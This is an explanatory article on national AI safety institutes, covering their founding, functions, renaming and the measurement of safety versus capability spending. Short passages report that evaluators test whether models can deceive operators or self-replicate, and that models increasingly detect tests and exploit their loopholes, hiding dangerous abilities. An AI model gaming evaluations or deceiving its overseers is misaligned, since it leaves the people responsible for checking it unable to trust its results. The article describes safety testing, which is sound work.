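# National AI safety institutes since 2023 and the debate over safety and capability spending

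## What AI safety institutes are and what counts as safety spending

An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and about a dozen governments now have one. Their names vary and keep changing. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these bodies by purpose and international role rather than by name, and "AI safety institute" is still a usable term for all of them.

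The institutes are also part of a debate over spending. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for the British institute, says that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". Some people in the field conclude that spending on safety should keep pace with spending on more capable systems. To judge that proposal, readers need to know which work counts as safety and what units to measure it in.

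### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives generating text, images and audio as examples. The definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model when rivals overtake it. The governments at Bletchley also used a relative standard. Their joint declaration, quoted by Araujo and colleagues, identified particular risks in models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

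It is hard to write rules around a boundary that keeps changing. In the summer of 2026, the White House completed a framework for voluntary testing of models before release. Transformer reported in *A secret AI framework won't work* that the framework applied to models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and national security risks, and that neither term was clearly defined. The framework also exempted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

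An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK founding paper set out four areas for early work. Testers would look at dual-use skills, which serve attackers as well as honest users, such as help with hacking, chemistry and biology, or large disinformation campaigns. They would study effects on society, such as biased outputs and psychological harm, partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. They would attack safeguards to find where they fail. Finally, on loss of control, they would check whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene.

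Tests before release matter most because the developer can still add protections or wait. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. A test can find a danger but cannot prove that a model is safe, because the testers may not have looked hard enough. The UK government said from the start that its institute would not declare any system safe and that it expected evaluators to sometimes underestimate what a system could do. Bengio and colleagues also found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

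### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In 2023 most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the public should not have to rely on developers "marking their own homework". He pointed to the pressure on companies to build the best model first, which discourages slow, careful testing. He also held that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The founding paper explained that tests for these risks draw on very sensitive knowledge that companies do not have. It also argued that company tests followed no common standard of quality and that outsiders could not verify the results.

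Sunak did not want to rush to regulate. He reasoned that lawmakers could hardly write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand, so the government would first learn to evaluate models itself. As a result, the UK institute had scientists but no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Bracknell News, a local newspaper, reported at the close of the summit that the agreement to test models before release was voluntary, though Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary later.

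Access therefore depended on companies' goodwill. Araujo and colleagues think that government status helped the institutes negotiate, because a company that refused might face tougher rules later. They also mention press reports that some companies had failed to cooperate, which the UK institute denied.

### What the institutes have in common

Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in 2024 and called them the first wave. They found three shared traits:

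- The institutes were technical. The US body hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered a way of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher.
- They kept to the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other agencies.
- They had no regulatory powers, which spared them much of the procedure and political conflict that come with such powers.

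First-wave institutes test what companies agree to share and report what they find. Unlike regulators, they cannot order a company to hand over information, change a product or pay a fine, and the company decides whether to release a model. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from the same period, is an exception among comparable bodies because it both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act.

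The first-wave institutes had three functions (research, standards and cooperation), and evaluations were part of all three. In their research, the institutes built tests, and the UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. They also studied broader questions, such as how to construct a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their standards work, they turned what they learned into guidance for others. The US body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, drafted guidelines in 2024 on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models.

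The institutes cooperated with companies and other governments through agreements. Before releasing its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in 2024, for example, Anthropic worked with the UK institute on a safety evaluation of the model, and the American institute also received the results.

Countries balanced these functions differently. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on tests from elsewhere. The UK institute has kept the broad mix since its name change. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, lists the institute's work as safety and security research, model evaluation and international coordination.

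### Safety work and capability work

An institute's budget counts as safety spending more or less by definition, but the line is harder to draw inside a company. Capability work is research and development meant to make AI systems more able. Safety work is the research, testing and safeguards meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on how AI companies divide their computing power, or compute, makes much the same distinction. At those companies, safety research, capability research and customers all need the same chips, so more for one use means less for the others.

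Training a stronger model is clearly capability work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the engineering side, in which people write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Safety work clearly includes testing whether a finished model can deceive its operators.

Training a model to follow instructions is both safety and capability work. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A model that does what its user meant is less likely to do damage through a misunderstanding, and it is also a better product. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, gives safety as the motive for the work and concedes that it may also add to other capabilities.

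In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between safety and capability. They scored 26 chat models on general capability, using a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the results with the models' scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a system follows its operators' goals. Scores on one alignment test, a set of 80 multi-turn questions called MT-Bench, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with general capability. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. A company could therefore raise its alignment score just by training a bigger model. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation between scores does not prove that every alignment technique adds capability.

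*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that come out of safety research, but it also gives examples of capability research that helped safety. One is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. It can make models more accurate, but also more robust and easier to monitor.

Anyone who wants to add up safety work therefore needs a rule for mixed cases, based on either purpose or effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the side of counting work as capabilities work. They want a definition that could support limits on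 the speed of AI progress, and a company under such limits would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety work. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work perfectly.

Spending totals depend on the rule used to classify the work. If work is classified by its purpose, a company can count instruction training as safety work. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the same training counts as capability work, so the company's safety total is lower even though its staff are doing the same work.

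### Four measures of effort

Even with an agreed definition, people measure effort in at least four ways: public budgets, capital spending, shares of compute and headcount.

Public budgets, the money governments give to bodies such as the institutes, are fairly easy to look up, but they cover different periods. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million until 2030 for the UK institute and $10 million for 2024/2025 for the American one. Comparing these figures requires converting them to the same currency and the same number of years. Public budgets also exclude what companies spend on safety themselves.

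Capital spending on AI, meaning money for long-lived assets (mostly data centres and chips), is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of developing more capable models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The frontier companies also use a good part of their own chips to serve customers.

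A compute share is the fraction of a company's computing power that goes to a given use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that companies report it publicly. The company reasoned that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It cautioned that this share cannot represent the whole safety effort, because safety research does not usually use as much compute as frontier training (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

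Safety's share of compute also depends heavily on which total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company's disclosure, in which capability research takes 64 per cent of all compute, research with little effect on capability takes 4 per cent, and classifiers that monitor for misuse take another 4 per cent. Customers and idle machines account for the rest. If all the research with little effect on capability is safety research, safety gets 4 per cent of total compute, or about 6 per cent of research compute. If the classifiers also count as safety work, and their compute is added to both the safety figure and the research total, the share rises to about 11 per cent.

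Headcount, the number of people working on safety, captures work that needs a lot of thought but few chips. However, people split their time between projects, and a count gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading researcher. Headcount is now becoming less useful because it leaves out work led by AI agents. IT之家 reported that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

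The worst confusion comes from ratios that combine two different measures. Dividing the American institute's $10 million by $1 trillion of capital spending gives a ratio of 1 to 100,000, which is a poor measure of safety's share of spending. The $10 million paid for one small agency and excludes every safety researcher at a private company. The $1 trillion buys buildings and chips around the world, many of which will be used for years to answer customers' questions. The two sums also come from different years. If a cloud company built another data centre for ordinary business customers, the ratio would fall even if nobody's safety or capability work changed. A share of one company's research compute over a stated week is a much narrower figure, but both of its parts cover the same organisation and period and use the same unit.

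## Founding documents and comparative studies: how the institutes spread

Britain's institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a broader job. The British government announced the taskforce in April 2023 to bring officials and industry experts together to work on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government wrote in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that the taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities, spread the technology through the economy and start pilots in public services within six months. Safety was part of the plan, largely because ministers thought it would win the trust of businesses and the public and so speed up adoption.

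Over the next seven months, safety became the team's main focus. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the job to a coming global summit on AI safety. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. Ministers then divided the original job, according to the government's founding paper for the institute. The institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while the science ministry took back the search for public-sector uses of AI and the work on national capability. Other governments later copied only the safety work.

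### Two announcements at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). The institute formally launched on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government's launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among those that had agreed to work with it.

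The countries at the summit also agreed to develop a report on the state of the science of advanced AI. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, and the institute was to house the secretariat.

The American institute dates from the same summit, which Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, attended. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that the new body would lead federal work on AI safety, especially evaluating the most advanced models. It would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to run tests. The department also promised to work with the British institute.

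The announcement also had a domestic reason. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that week, and NIST (2023), the standards agency that became the institute's host, described the institute as part of its response to the order. The American institute did not yet exist when it was announced. It began operating in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

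### Japan, the European Union and Singapore

Japan founded the next institute. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is under the economy ministry. The institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) traces its background to the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started as G7 president in 2023 and which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that October.

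METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave Japan's AI Safety Institute the provisional duties of studying standards and methods for evaluating AI safety and working with its American and British counterparts. According to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set it up jointly. They also defined "AI safety" broadly to include fairness, privacy and transparency.

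The European Commission created the EU AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February. Some accounts wrongly date the founding to May 2024. Negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission wanted to start preparing for enforcement before the law's formal adoption. It told the Office to build tests for general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible breaches of the rules. The Office also had to promote the use of trustworthy AI and support European competitiveness.

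Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, as Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports. The centre had opened at the university in 2022 to work on technologies that build trust in the digital economy. It kept its name after the designation, although some accounts call the change a renaming, and its *About Us* describes it as the home of the institute.

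At the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, sets policy and deals with foreign partners, while a university centre leads the technical work. According to the institute's *About Us* page, one of its two main areas of testing is whether AI works safely across languages and cultures, since some failures appear only in languages other than English.

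### From Seoul to San Francisco

Singapore designated its institute one day after governments at the AI Seoul Summit released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Raimondo launched a network of institutes at the summit, which was the successor to Bletchley, and CSIS treats the statement as the network's founding document. The signatories wanted to speed up the science of AI safety and make their institutes' work compatible. They wrote, in a passage quoted by CSIS, that their cooperation "may include" joint research, shared resources and the exchange of evaluations, but they set no specific goals and created no mechanism for reaching them.

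Signing did not oblige a country to build anything. In September 2024, four months after Seoul, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* left Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea out of its comparison of signatories because they had announced so little about their plans. That month Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the membership for the first meeting. The list included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, which had looked like potential members.

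The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Their mission statement, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued on 21 November, named four areas of work:

- On research, members planned to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
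- On testing, they planned to work towards common best practices, possibly through joint tests and an exchange of results from tests at home.
- On guidance, they planned to develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
- On inclusion, they planned to share information and tools with countries at every level of development.

The members qualified every one of these statements of intention with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and limited the whole list to what their mandates allowed, so a member could refuse to share a result without breaking any promise. Before the meeting, CSIS had urged the governments to agree on deliverables and timelines and to think about leadership and voting. The mission statement has no deadlines or voting rules, and no member committed to pay for anything or to test any particular model.

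The meeting at least divided up some work. The Japanese institute reports discussions on three tracks: the risks of AI-generated content, joint testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Japan and Singapore chaired the session on evaluating models in several languages.

Despite its name, the Network was also open to countries without an institute, because the statement covered both institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". At the launch, France, Kenya and Australia had no institute. France had a programme for evaluating AI but had not named it as its institute, and CSIS noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would create one. France and Australia later created institutes. Kenya, the Network's only African member, has published no details of an institute of its own.

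### Canada, South Korea and the later foundings

Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024, nine days before the Network issued its mission statement. The government had promised the money in April, before the Seoul summit. According to the launch notice, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the government placed a small office inside the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and gave most of the research to two other organisations. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) would fund projects that scientists proposed, and the National Research Council, a federal body, would carry out projects that the government chose, on matters such as cybersecurity. The risks the department lists include fraud, impersonation and systems that could hinder human oversight.

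South Korea announced its plan for a safety institute at the Seoul summit and opened it in November 2024 inside the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the act took effect in January 2026. It provides for a safety institute to analyse risks and work with others on them, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the institute was already running when parliament voted.

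The American institute rested on executive action, so technology companies sent two letters in 2024 asking Congress to authorise it in law, according to CSIS.

India and France announced AI safety institutes on consecutive days. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. Universities, research institutes and private partners carry out its projects under a hub-and-spoke model. Vaishnaw wanted domestic research that used Indian data and reflected the country's languages and cultures. India was not one of the Network's ten founding members.

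France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security on 31 January. The institute built on a joint programme for evaluating AI that two public research bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE, had announced the previous May.

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, a year after helping to found the Network. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It is the newest in the table, which lists each body's host and powers when it was founded. Some institutes have since changed hosts, including the British one, now called the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Cabinet Office.

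| Jurisdiction | Founding date | Host at founding | Power over developers at founding | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI |
| United States | Announced November 2023, operating from early 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None | Develop standards and tests, especially for the most advanced models |
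| European Union | 24 January 2024 | European Commission | Investigates breaches of the AI Act, which can lead to fines | Implement the AI Act, evaluate models and promote trustworthy AI |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Study standards and methods for evaluating AI safety |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024, in a centre from 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | None | Test AI and help fill gaps in safety science |
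| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Understand the risks of advanced AI and develop responses |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | Research AI safety risks and cooperate with others |
| India | Announced 30 January 2025 | Hub with partner institutions | None announced | Support safe and ethical use of AI through domestic research |
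| France | 31 January 2025 | National government | None announced | Evaluate AI and its security |
| Australia | Announced 25 November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None announced | AI safety |
| Kenya | No institute announced | None | None | Takes part in the Network |

China has stayed outside the Network. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues examined a Chinese AI Safety Network that some writers treat as the country's equivalent of an institute. It linked several Chinese organisations but seemed to have little government involvement, and its website was in English only. The researchers could not tell whether the projects listed there came from the Chinese network itself or were work its members would have done anyway. On that evidence, it looked more like a shared label for existing research than a state body for testing models.

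### How far the later bodies depart from the British model

The EU AI Office differs most from the other institutes. Under the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission formally decides on the fine, and the Office, which is part of the Commission, investigates and helps prepare the decision.

The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the EU Office should not count as a safety institute. It had the widest remit in the group, and the Commission had given it an institute's duties only after the Network was announced. The Centre also compared how quickly each body hired. The British taskforce had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days of its leadership announcement. The American institute had hired a head of AI safety within 74 days. By the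 Centre's count, the EU Office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch.

The Centre took this as a sign that new bodies move faster than ones built from existing institutions. Three cases are weak evidence for that, and the Centre itself named Singapore as an exception, since it had also adapted an existing institution but had already red-teamed a frontier model (attacked it to look for weaknesses). The EU Office's slow start might have had more to do with the Commission's hiring rules or the large amount of legal work the AI Act brought.

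CSIS compared the bodies by function, using a list of nine possible functions it drew from public statements. It found that most members planned to perform the same seven, including research, building tests, evaluating models and publishing guidelines. The other two were investigating breaches of domestic rules, which only the EU Office does, and encouraging innovation at home. CSIS concluded that this overlap was a strong basis for cooperation.

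The Japanese institute was less optimistic than CSIS, finding that differences in how governments organize decisions make coordination harder. It observed that Britain had put policy and technical decisions together in one ministry, that the Americans split them between two departments and a standards agency, and that in Japan the Cabinet Office and ministries direct an institute housed elsewhere. Both can be right, because CSIS was comparing what the institutes planned to do, while the Japanese institute was describing who has to approve it.

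Araujo, Fort and Guest grouped the institutes into waves. They suggested that France might begin a second wave with more emphasis on innovation and the benefits of AI, which could appeal to developing countries. They noted that discussion in India focused on what AI would do for health, education and farming. The later institutes are too mixed to make up a single second wave. India's, which stresses domestic research and local data, fits the forecast fairly well. Canada's, which opened a month after their study, does not, because it concentrates on the risks of advanced AI. Australia's does not fit either. It adopted the word "safety" in its name in November 2025, after Britain and the United States had both dropped it.

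All three studies date from the autumn of 2024, when most of the institutes were new or not yet set up, and they are not fully independent. Araujo and colleagues took most of the entries in their overview of the institutes from work by the Centre for Future Generations. Microsoft paid for the CSIS study and was one of the companies that had asked Congress to authorise the American institute. This is a reason for caution about the study's favourable account of relations between the institutes and the companies, though it does not make the findings wrong.

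A larger problem is that the studies had to rely on what governments said they would do. A founding document is good evidence of an institute's date, host and legal powers, but not of whether the institute works. By October 2024 all three first-wave institutes had announced plans for evaluations, but Araujo and colleagues found that only the British one had published significant work on evaluations. The Centre for Future Generations warned that some institutes' stated goals might differ from their visible actions.

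### Why so many governments did the same thing

Araujo and colleagues did not study why the institutes spread, and no one has tested the possible causes systematically. The dates and documents best fit a mixed explanation, in which Britain supplied the name and the focus on testing, summits supplied the deadlines, and most governments gave the work to an agency or research centre they already had.

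The evidence that summit diplomacy helped the institutes spread is mostly timing. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the Bletchley summit, South Korea and Singapore around the Seoul summit, and Canada just before the San Francisco meeting. India and France acted shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025. CSIS had predicted that France might use that summit for such an announcement.

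The summits better explain when governments announced their institutes than why they decided to create them. Britain set up its taskforce before any summit, Canada had set money aside before the Seoul summit, and the EU timed its AI Office to the AI Act. Germany and Italy signed the same Seoul statement as Canada but were not among the Network's founding members. Australia also signed it, but took 18 months to announce an institute.

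Other governments may also have imitated Britain. Araujo and colleagues trace the idea to the British taskforce and find that the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. Japan's launch notice named both the British and the American institutes as partners. It is less clear that the United States imitated Britain, because it announced its institute at the same summit where Britain launched its own, and an executive order had already given NIST much of the work. The two governments probably developed their plans side by side.

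The case for British influence on the EU is weak. The Commission cited the G7's principles and code of conduct in its founding decision and mentioned neither Bletchley nor any safety institute. Governments adopted a label and a main activity from Britain, but few copied the rest of the British design, a new team of technical specialists at the centre of a ministry.

Access to developers explains the British and American institutes much better than the others. The British founding paper stated that the institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. Most governments could not expect such access. Araujo and colleagues doubted that Japan, Canada or the EU had the resources, staff and access to top companies to evaluate frontier systems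 except as partners of Britain and the United States.

An institute may have given those governments a way to get test results second-hand, through the Network. That would be a sensible reason to found one, although the Network's members promised to share results only "as appropriate". Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, so being first did not guarantee access either.

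Governments most often cited a shortage of expertise as their reason for founding institutes. Sunak argued for learning about the technology before regulating it, and the European Commission wrote that it was "necessary to develop expertise" at Union level. CSIS made the related point that diplomats without much technical knowledge often negotiate international agreements. The G7 code of conduct, for example, includes instructions to identify and reduce risks but little guidance on how developers should do so.

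The shortage of AI expertise within government was probably real, but nearly every government had it in 2023, so it cannot explain why some built an institute and others did not. A new institute also did not always bring that expertise into government. Canada, for example, relied heavily on researchers at CIFAR and at three existing AI institutes in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto.

The Centre for Future Generations suggested that rivalry also encouraged more countries to set up institutes, because each wanted to shape international rules according to its own vision. The companies lobbying Congress in October 2024 provided some evidence of this when they pointed out that other nations were founding their own institutes. At the launches, Britain promised to become a "global hub" for safety research and Canada to move to "the forefront of global efforts", but this is weaker evidence because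 ministers make similar claims about most new agencies.

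## Case histories: the renaming and reorganisation of the institutes

Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the international Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. In 2026, a new British government moved the British institute into the prime minister's department. That same year, the American centre lost two directors, stopped publishing some of its findings and came under closer White House control.

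### Britain: from "safety" to "security"

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the first of the institutes to change its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

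The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its written remit, because the founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs among the effects on society that testers should study. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and most of it seems to have stayed the same. The institute continued to test frontier models, and in February 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. It also kept more of its social research than the word "security" in its new name suggests. In December 2025 it published findings on how many people in Britain use chatbots for emotional support.

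Another motive may have been that "security" was an easier word to share with the US administration. A few days before Kyle spoke, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kyle did not give this as a reason, and the case for it rests mostly on the timing.

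In July 2026, Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to a new department, the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees the institute.

The institute already had close links to the centre of government. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Transformer also found that although the institute has no regulatory powers, it contributes to the work of regulators and of the National Cyber Security Centre. It is too early to tell whether the new host will change what the institute tests.

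### The United States: a new name in June 2025

The American institute began with a wide remit. NIST based the institute's May 2024 strategic vision on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The risks it addressed included those to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024) lists the institute's tasks as testing advanced models, writing evaluation guidelines, and doing and coordinating technical research.

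President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, which removed part of the basis for the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The heading of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

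According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed as national security for too long, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd criticism of the institute, which had never had the power to regulate anyone.

Lutnick gave the US centre these tasks:

- It would evaluate the capabilities of American and foreign systems and look for vulnerabilities in them.
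- It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", in words that Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted.
- It would investigate harmful foreign influence through the AI systems of adversaries.
- It would write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.
- It would be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

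Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the centre as continuing the old mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the day after the announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because it called for the centre to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. A year later Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic".

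### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the US centre, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, but Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

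If the White House made the decision, it was already choosing the centre's leaders six months before anyone reported a formal change in who the centre answered to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) supports this version. It relayed a story from the news website The Information, in which a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios (director of science and technology policy) and Sean Cairncross (national cyber director), to co-manage the centre at about that time.

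Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by early November. Some in Congress suspected that the White House had forced Fall out too, but the evidence for that is weaker than in Burns's case.

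### What the US centre stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. In it he directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Trump also called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release.

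A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had directed the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into practice. Gizmodo summarised the Journal's account in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The direction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to continue its internal testing and its work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

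The centre could have published its overall findings and left out the dangerous details, as testers often do. There is a reasonable case for keeping such details secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could be useful to attackers.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. The first letter came from the Republican senator Ted Budd, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, although the Associated Press later dated the members' questions to August. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

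On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Lutnick a list of questions to answer by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked the department to justify the departures of both directors, the block on reports, and the removal of documents about testing agreements with technology companies. In May, according to Transformer, the department had taken details of agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website without explanation.

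Khanna also raised reports that the centre's latest evaluations omitted findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan of 2025 had told the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

The halt was limited in scope. On 8 July, the centre released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model. Two weeks later, the centre and the British institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on another Chinese model. In October, the company Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that it had developed through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

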